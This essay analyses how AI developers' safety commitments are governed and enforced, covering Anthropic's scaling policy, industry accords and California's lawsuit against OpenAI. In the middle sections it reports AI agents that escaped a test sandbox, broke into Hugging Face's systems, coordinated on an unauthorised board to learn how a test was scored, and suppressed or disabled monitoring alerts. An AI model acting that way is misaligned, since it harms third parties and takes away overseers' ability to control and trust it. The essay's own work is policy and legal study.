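Anthropic's main justification is that one developer's restraint may not make the world safer. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that a pause might not even serve as a warning, because he expects most people would see it as a false alarm as long as the evidence of danger is inconclusive.

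The argument holds only if rivals are close enough to take Anthropic's place, a pause would fail to prompt governments to act, and Anthropic's presence at the front itself makes the outcome safer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing the last of these, because it earns its revenue by staying at the front. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it stops and less careful developers race ahead, has not yet arisen.

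If the premises hold, they are reasons to oppose a court order that stops only one company and to support a law that stops every company in the same position. Anthropic's recommendation that outside bodies govern all the leading developers follows from the same reasoning. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, point out that by this logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

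### What an unenforced policy can achieve inside a company

Karnofsky bases his positive case on what happened inside Anthropic. Although he never expected commitments to be ironclad, he expected a company to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard it had publicly associated with safety. He thinks this happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

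To make Claude resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons, many departments with other priorities had to cooperate. Engineers had to build classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same protections. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, took part in many of these decisions. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy.

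A court seems poorly suited to this work. Most of the decisions were small, many were technical, and few would have harmed anyone in a way that gave them reason to sue. An officer inside the company can object before a decision is final. Public reporting also adds some pressure. Karnofsky recalls colleagues hesitating over a change because they would have to explain it in the next update to a published safety report.

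His evidence has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he is describing work he took part in, and he is unsure whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth the effort. The success also came under the old policy, which Anthropic says in its announcement was meant to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. The episode therefore shows that an unenforced commitment can change a company's behaviour when its staff believe that missing it would delay a launch. It is less clear that a list of non-binding goals will do the same.

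The Roadmap's early record is encouraging. In February Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Unlike many corporate targets, the goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

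### Two replies to the rewrite

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They see three options that Anthropic had once it believed it could not meet the higher standards alone. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use an escape clause. The 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and a later version extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer something in return. They prefer the third option because relying on the escape clause would have given Anthropic a continuing reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

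They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have been an obvious breach and might have brought in regulators. Anthropic will attract much less attention if it publishes a long report in which it concludes that the danger is high and then justifies going ahead. Their concern is limited because they think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest commitments it could easily have added, such as requiring board approval before deploying a model above a certain capability.

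The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly and in advance, and he does not want the company to pause senselessly just because it once promised to. But he maintains that it broke promises people had relied on, and that it should face consequences even if breaking them was the right decision.

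Much of his evidence concerns what employees told people. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, saying that Anthropic staff assured him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the first policy and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they have proved, and he called this poor judgement. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression. The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about their implications. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, which would make any contract claim difficult, but it also benefited from people's belief that it would never drop the commitment to pause.

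Karnofsky relies on embarrassment to make companies keep unenforced commitments, yet he also complains that people treat any loosening of a policy as dishonourable. Mowshowitz's most damaging reply is that public anger at broken commitments was the enforcement mechanism. If companies can escape that anger by revising the policy first, little remains to hold them to their word. Mowshowitz would prefer that they call their plans intentions rather than commitments.

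Karnofsky argues that people should judge each revision on its merits. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons and easy enough to change bad ones. This is reasonable, but members of the public rarely have the information to tell good revisions from bad ones. A well-informed reviewer might, so the case for leaving commitments out of court depends heavily on how good the review is.

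### How version 3.4 works, step by step

The procedure centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic's own specialists draft. It covers every model the company has publicly released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The reports appear every three to six months rather than at each launch, so Anthropic may release a model before a Risk Report covers it. The company promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy's approval steps apply to Risk Reports.

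Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows the kind of claims a reviewer has to judge. Two of its central claims are that undetected, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, the company's other protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The report also lists limitations, including that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and might recognise more often than it thinks that they are being tested. It includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A specialist with access to the evidence can challenge this kind of reasoning. A court could more easily establish whether Anthropic had published the report and whether it had misstated what it knew than judge the reasoning.

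After drafting a report, Anthropic asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. These critics cannot block anything, but their comments go to the people who decide and later to the company's directors, so the report's writers cannot simply bury an objection.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Since both must approve, either could presumably hold up a plan by refusing, although the policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The officer also interprets the policy in doubtful cases. An officer willing to confront the chief executive could make this a serious check, but the officer works for the company.

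After deciding, the two must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects directors of Anthropic. This ordinarily serves only as notice. The board can still overrule management, as any board can. The trustees can object, and over time they can choose different directors, but they cannot block the decision themselves.

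One exception concerns marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. Anthropic may use this argument as part of its case for going ahead, but if it plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Where Anthropic also judges the industry-wide danger to be high, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The rule puts the strongest internal check on the argument that Williams and Freund thought most open to abuse, though management first judges whether the argument played a major role.

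#### When outsiders must review a report

External review is compulsory only if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81.

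Williams and Freund called the threshold in version 3.0 a very high bar. In July Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross it if AI sped up research dramatically but the overall pace of progress held steady because other sources of progress were slowing. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not necessarily signal. The change also means a company could rely heavily on AI to build its next models without having to call in a reviewer.

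A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so management cannot block the finding by disagreeing. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. It still has some of the old incentive not to declare that threshold crossed, because crossing it can bring in outside reviewers and activates what is left of the pledge to pause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead.

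Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, in April, gave the Trust's trustees the power to request an external review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and required Anthropic to brief them regularly (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, regardless of how capable the models are or how much the company has redacted. This makes requesting a review the Trust's most useful power in ordinary times. However, the review may be private, in which case the public would learn nothing from it.

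Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must have no close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid organisations whose survival depends entirely on work from companies like itself. At least one reviewer sees each section of the report, redacted only where the law requires it or where Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights.

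Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The comments cover whether the report contains enough information, how sound its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and whether the redactions are justified. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to publish, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They cannot delay a release, and the board may already have considered the report by the time they comment. Anthropic is working towards having the external review finished first and may later require it.

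#### What staff and the yearly check can do

Any Anthropic employee may report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. They can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee who reported and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, but it may choose whether to tell the public.

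Employees can report only what they can see. In July Anthropic stopped promising to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 people, and the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. The company cites security and its rapid growth. Both reasons are plausible, but the change also means that fewer employees could notice if a redaction hid something important.

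About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check covers only procedural compliance, so a reckless decision could pass it.

| Step | Who can object | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafting and internal criticism** | Staff and invited outsiders | Nobody |
| **Decision by management** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them, by withholding approval |
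| **Notice to the board and the Trust** | Directors and trustees | The board, by overruling management |
| **Approval when marginal risk plays a major role** | Directors and trustees | The board or the Trust, by refusing approval |
| **External review** | The reviewers, usually in public | Nobody |
| **Staff reports of a breach** | Any employee | Management or the board, if they act on the report |
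| **Yearly check of procedure** | The outside organisation | Nobody |

The right-hand column lists nobody outside Anthropic's own governance. The Trust comes closest to an independent check with power, but the board need only consult the trustees before changing any part of the policy. On paper, the board could even remove the trustees' right to request reviews, though directors elected by the Trust might well refuse. In a second post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz wrote that only a few parts of the policy matter, including the points at which the chief executive, the board and the Trust could block a major advance. Because Anthropic can alter the rest at any time, he concluded that the system depends on trust in the people who run it.

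### Other companies, and an agreement among them

Google DeepMind and Meta leave more to management. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body decides whether the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities is adequate. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same year, a leadership team decides whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Neither document creates a body like Anthropic's Trust or gives an outsider a veto.

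The companies moved towards a common arrangement on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said that he would also name someone to oversee it. That appointment would add government oversight to the three layers inside or around each company. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding".

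A shared agreement partly addresses Anthropic's worry about acting alone, because competitors accept similar checks at the same time. But a signatory that ignores its auditor risks little beyond bad publicity. The agreement may still have some indirect legal effect, because laws against deception can apply to a signatory that falsely claims to comply.

Earlier that month Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outsiders much more access. In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, independent assessors who would work inside the developers. Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment.

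An embedded evaluator could remedy a weakness of the review in version 3.4, in which outsiders mostly read the company's own account of itself. Someone working alongside the staff could watch tests as they run, ask why a result is missing and raise a concern before a decision is final. Whether this amounts to accountability depends on what the evaluator may publish and whether they have a say over releases. An evaluator who can't publish anything mainly helps management, even with full access. One who may publish but has no say over releases has the same power as Anthropic's existing reviewers, but can use it sooner and with better information.

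On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy left him free to do this, since Anthropic had said in it that the company would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment required it. Supporters of flexible commitments can fairly point out that giving up the old pledge did not stop Anthropic from holding back. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The halt to general release could meet that condition if it lasts, but Anthropic is also free to decide when it ends.

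## The case for enforcement in court

Anthropic can end its pause whenever its managers think best, and OpenAI has so far decided for itself what "specified" means in its promise to halt at Critical. Supporters of enforcement in court object to this arrangement itself, whatever the companies decide. A company that borrows money cannot decide for itself whether it has defaulted, and supporters see no reason to treat a promise about catastrophic risk less strictly.

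A developer acting in good faith can still judge itself badly. Staff who have worked on a model for months will tend to prefer the reading of a rule that lets them release it. When the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and then adopted the reading that favoured it. California judges do roughly the opposite in contract cases, reading a term against the party who wrote it if it is still unclear after they have tried other ways of interpreting it.

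A court can also order a company to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions under oath, and it can punish anyone who refuses. The developer can see and answer the evidence against it. The judge normally gives reasons in public, so a ruling on what "sufficiently minimize" requires would guide every other developer that has made a similar promise.

Penalties matter most when developers are competing closely. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by breaching a commitment and releasing a model a month early, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would penalise the breach. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the breach unprofitable. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, so a court would have to find more than 100 violations to impose a penalty that large. A court order blocking the release works better because it removes the gain. If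 the same law binds rivals, a developer that obeys it is at less of a disadvantage.

Finally, most of the people a dangerous model might hurt have no say in how its developer is governed. They did not agree to the tests, they cannot vote for directors, and many of them are not customers. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, and the attack on its servers led to the first state lawsuit over an AI developer's loss of control of its agents.

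### What happened in July

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can find and exploit software flaws, inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They got out, reached an outside system and used it to enter Hugging Face.

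IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's technical reconstruction. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including roughly two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems. The agents exploited two flaws in dataset-processing software, one that exposed passwords and other credentials and one that let them run their own code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

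METR independently investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were apparently trying to do well on a test.

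OpenAI published its own account of the attack on 26 August. It said several models had taken part, mainly an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accepts much of this account but blames OpenAI for the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told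 it, days after the attack.

The public learned most of the facts about the attack without a court, because Hugging Face, METR and OpenAI all published reports within weeks. This favours review, but those reports covered only one incident. According to the state, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. If that is right, an official with a subpoena obtained a figure that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily.

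Hearing both sides in court could also clarify the number of incidents, because each side could make the other say exactly what it is counting. Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents" when he announced the suit, which a casual reader could take to mean 80 attacks like the one on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI says that most of the cases it has found were of low severity, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

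### California's two claims

The first claim in *People v. OpenAI* is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent them from breaking out and doing damage. It alleges that OpenAI also claimed to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI was not following its own internal policies.

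Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, as the Associated Press reported. This would show that the monitoring was weak, but not by itself that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading. That depends on exactly what the company had said and what was true at the time. OpenAI could defend a vague word like "robust" as opinion, but a statement that somebody was always watching would be much easier to disprove.

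OpenAI might argue that statements about its research practices are not advertising. California's Supreme Court heard a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which an activist sued Nike over press releases and letters defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that such factual statements about a company's own operations could count as commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading. The parties settled before any trial on whether Nike's statements were false. The ruling still helps Bonta, since OpenAI's customers might care how it tests models, as Nike's might care how its shoes are made.

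The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials act against conditions that harm a whole community, such as pollution or a blocked road. The state argues that unsafe testing exposes anyone with an internet connection to attack, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The outcome of this claim is harder to predict. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend the doctrine to opioid marketing. OpenAI can also argue that the July attack hit one company and that the wider danger to the public is still mostly a prediction.

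The complaint's first page lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute as the state's legal grounds, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, as an unlawful practice, but Bonta seeks the older law's penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. That law probably appeals to the state partly because it covers any misleading business statement, so the state doesn't first have to establish which of OpenAI's documents counts as its framework.

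The size of the penalties would depend on how a judge counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by OpenAI Group and one by the OpenAI Foundation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If each misleading communication counted separately, the total could be enormous. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the company had sent out a very large number of deceptive materials.

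Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance, return money or property it gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. An order on testing would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could affect OpenAI's future experiments.

OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that all the major AI developers had found in their own models. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to an "extensive and transparent effort" since July to understand misaligned behaviour, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The reply is partly persuasive, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have also said that their models carried out similar attacks. But that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. No court had ruled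 on either claim when the first reports of the suit appeared.

### What would remain if OpenAI had promised nothing

Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state as accusing OpenAI of deficient safety procedures, disregard for public safety, testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading statements. Only the accusation of misleading statements depends on OpenAI having said something.

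| What California alleges | Legal route | If OpenAI had made no public statement |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI misdescribed its monitoring and sandboxes** | Unfair Competition Law, as a fraudulent practice | The allegation would fail |
| **OpenAI broke its internal policies** | Evidence for either claim | It would still help show that OpenAI knew of the danger and of a precaution |
| **Its agents entered other organisations' systems without permission** | Unfair Competition Law, as an unlawful practice | The allegation would stand |
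| **It tested dangerous models without adequate containment** | Unfair Competition Law, as an unfair practice, and public nuisance | The allegation would stand |

Even the first row mostly concerns descriptions of what OpenAI was already doing, such as monitoring its models, rather than promises. California's suit is therefore an imperfect test of whether a court will enforce a safety commitment. A judge could find against OpenAI on containment without ruling on its promises.

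A smaller lawsuit does not rely on OpenAI's statements at all. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in the same court on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing someone or something else to access them, without permission. LASST relies on the state's new rule that a defendant may not blame an AI for acting autonomously.

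That rule does not settle whether OpenAI acted "knowingly", since OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards. LASST would have to show that running such agents in an insecure sandbox was enough to meet that standard. Its lawyers could cite OpenAI's published warnings about dangerous cyber capabilities.

If ordinary law already covers the attack, enforceable commitments are most useful before anyone has broken into anything. Nuisance law can sometimes stop a danger in advance, but the state has to prove that the danger is serious and that the testing is unreasonable. If a developer has promised, for example, to disconnect its test machines from the internet, and a statute such as SB 53 makes the promise binding, the state only has to prove that the machines were connected, and the court does not have to decide how dangerous the experiment was.

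### Promises a court could use

Court enforcement works only if the commitment is precise enough for somebody to prove a breach. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, has long experience with this problem. It can let a risky deal proceed if the companies agree to precautions, such as keeping sensitive data away from a foreign owner. By law, such an agreement must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

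*Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire essay by someone who negotiated these agreements, applies the test to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord's main sentence says that the companies "believe" each of them "should" implement four layers of controls and audits. A company that never hired an auditor could still truthfully say it believed it should. Government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a signatory had broken them.

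The word "will" appears only near the end of the accord, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The firmest wording therefore applies to the easiest commitment to keep, though an outsider could at least find out whether the companies had met.

The four layers might well be effective if the companies built them, since an outside auditor with full access could catch many problems. The accord does much worse on the rest of the test. Verification requires a promise specific enough to check, and monitoring requires someone with a duty to check it and a right of access. Enforcement requires a consequence, and Trump's phrase "morally binding" does not supply one. A better commitment might read: "By 1 March each company will appoint an auditor, give it access to all records of safety tests, and publish its findings within 30 days." Because "will"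 in a voluntary document is only a promise, even this wording would need a law or a contract to make it enforceable.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has legal authority to penalise companies that breach their agreements with it. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had breached an agreement connected with its merger with Sprint by failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of the incidents promptly. The committee imposed the penalty itself, without a trial. It also has leverage that most officials lack, because companies sign its agreements to get a deal approved. It normally keeps those agreements confidential, so it is a better model for drafting commitments than for telling the public how well a company has kept them.

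Bonta had similar leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring in return for binding commitments, including the safety committee, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a digest of reporting by Politico. The attack happened within a year. An enforceable promise to have a committee evidently does not guarantee that the sandbox will hold, so which commitments are binding matters as much as whether any are.

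The Midas Project's two complaints under SB 53 show what evidence a judge could use to assess more specific commitments. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court could ask for the framework's earlier drafts, the Safety Advisory Group's notes and the number of staff using the model. This evidence might show whether OpenAI had always limited its rule to models with long-range autonomy or adopted that interpretation later, when it needed one.

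Resolving the dispute over the missing risk tiers would require even less evidence, because the main documents are already public. Neither complaint requires estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but the group needs the attorney general to act on them.

### Slow courts and late remedies

Litigation is slow. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, notes that a federal inquiry like the FTC's can take years, and the lead paint case is a discouraging precedent for public nuisance suits. Santa Clara County filed it in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A model at the frontier when a suit began would be long obsolete 19 years later.

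In OpenAI's case, four months passed between the July attack and California's suit. On 20 September, after OpenAI had announced stronger security, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California says OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but did not stop the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. A lawsuit could hardly have moved fast enough to stop that run, but an order made after the July attack might have stopped it by requiring the company's systems to halt automatically when an agent escapes.

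California judges can issue injunctions before a trial. Normally they weigh how likely each side is to win against the harm each would suffer in the meantime. When a public body sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this. A judge can therefore grant a preliminary injunction within weeks. But the plaintiff must first persuade the judge with limited evidence about a technical system that few outsiders have seen, and a badly written order could delay useful safety tests.

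The other problem with timing is that money paid afterwards cannot repair a catastrophe. November Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four nonprofits, cites Anthropic's admission to prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. No developer could pay for such harm either. Since a company can lose no more than it owns, the threat of damages is weakest for the worst accidents.

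This counts against relying on lawsuits by victims, but it supports making safety commitments enforceable. A company can be penalized for breaking a commitment even if nobody was hurt, and the penalty can be an amount it can afford. The nonprofits want the more drastic remedy of injunctions against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that none of them has a realistic plan for preventing further harm. A judge would find it much easier to order a company to keep a stated precaution than to decide what all five should be allowed to build.

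### Who sues, and what the public learns

Public enforcement depends on officials, who have other priorities and limited staff. In April 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI because it did not see how the suit served the state's public interest (Mathew, 2025, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The office may have been right, since Musk was a competitor with his own interests, but nobody else could have made the state join.

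California also has a great deal of money at stake. According to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the funding helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general might reasonably hesitate to sue one of those companies. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that the money is not decisive, but he did so after an attack that had been in the news for months. He would face much less pressure to sue over a missed testing schedule that got little publicity.

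Having more than one official who can act helps enforcement. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the FTC is investigating the whole industry. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had already sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users, also combining claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance. It is seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable as well, which an executive may take more seriously than a fine on the company.

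Private suits can fill some of the gaps. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue OpenAI after Hugging Face indicated that it would not and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. A victim may have business reasons not to sue, even when the public would benefit from a ruling.

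LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI has hacked it. This could be an obstacle, because Californians voted in 2004 to limit private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property. A suit like the one against Nike would now be harder to bring. The state's Supreme Court relaxed this limit somewhat in 2023, when it held that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time and resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. LASST would have to show that it did so for reasons other than preparing its lawsuit. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

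When many parties can sue, developers also risk overlapping and inconsistent orders. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is a real concern under public enforcement, because an order that binds one developer leaves its rivals free to continue. The nonprofits' suit against five companies avoids this problem, as does a statute that applies to every large developer, though someone still has to choose which breach to pursue first.

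A lawsuit can bring out evidence that a company would not otherwise publish. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must disclose relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. The state says it needs such an account and alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

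Much of what OpenAI hands over may never reach the public. Judges often let parties keep discovery material confidential, and they would have good reason to here, because a detailed account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help someone attack the next one. In California, a judge can seal evidence that a party relies on at trial only for an overriding reason. But as Myrow points out, the public gets to see inside a company this way only if the parties do not settle first. Bonta could refuse to settle unless OpenAI publishes an account of all the incidents, but he might have to give up some of the penalties or some of the changes to its testing in exchange.

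## Review bodies with the law behind them

A judge with all of OpenAI's records may still be unable to tell whether a model was safe to release. A specialist in testing AI might be able to tell, but OpenAI could withhold its records or ignore the specialist's conclusion. People who favour the middle position want experts to judge whether a developer's safety decisions were sound, and the law to determine who may act as an expert, what the developer must show them and what consequences their findings have.

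US law already handles company accounts in roughly this way. It requires companies listed on a stock exchange to hire an independent accounting firm and forbids them to mislead the accountants. The accountants judge whether the accounts are fair, and a court normally becomes involved only when somebody accuses the company or the accountants of wrongdoing.

Designs for AI review bodies differ most in what a reviewer's finding leads to. A finding could protect the developer from lawsuits, serve as evidence in one, embarrass the developer publicly or stop a release. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 is a good case for comparing these designs, because it led to a dispute over whether the model's High cyber rating alone required misalignment safeguards or whether the model also had to be capable of long-range autonomy.

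### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for review

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed letting developers opt in to supervision by a government-authorised private body. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people for wrongful harm) when customers misuse its models. If a criminal used a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

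Ball doubts that a legislature can write good technical rules for a field that changes this fast. He estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves by around 400 per cent a year. Computing is also getting cheaper, so he expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within 12 months. Legal thresholds based on model size also become outdated quickly. Several did not cover the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced but gained much of their ability from a later stage of training.

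He would therefore have the private bodies supervise whole companies, including their research practices and the models they use only internally. This would help in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the disputed safeguards concerned large-scale use inside OpenAI. A private body could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

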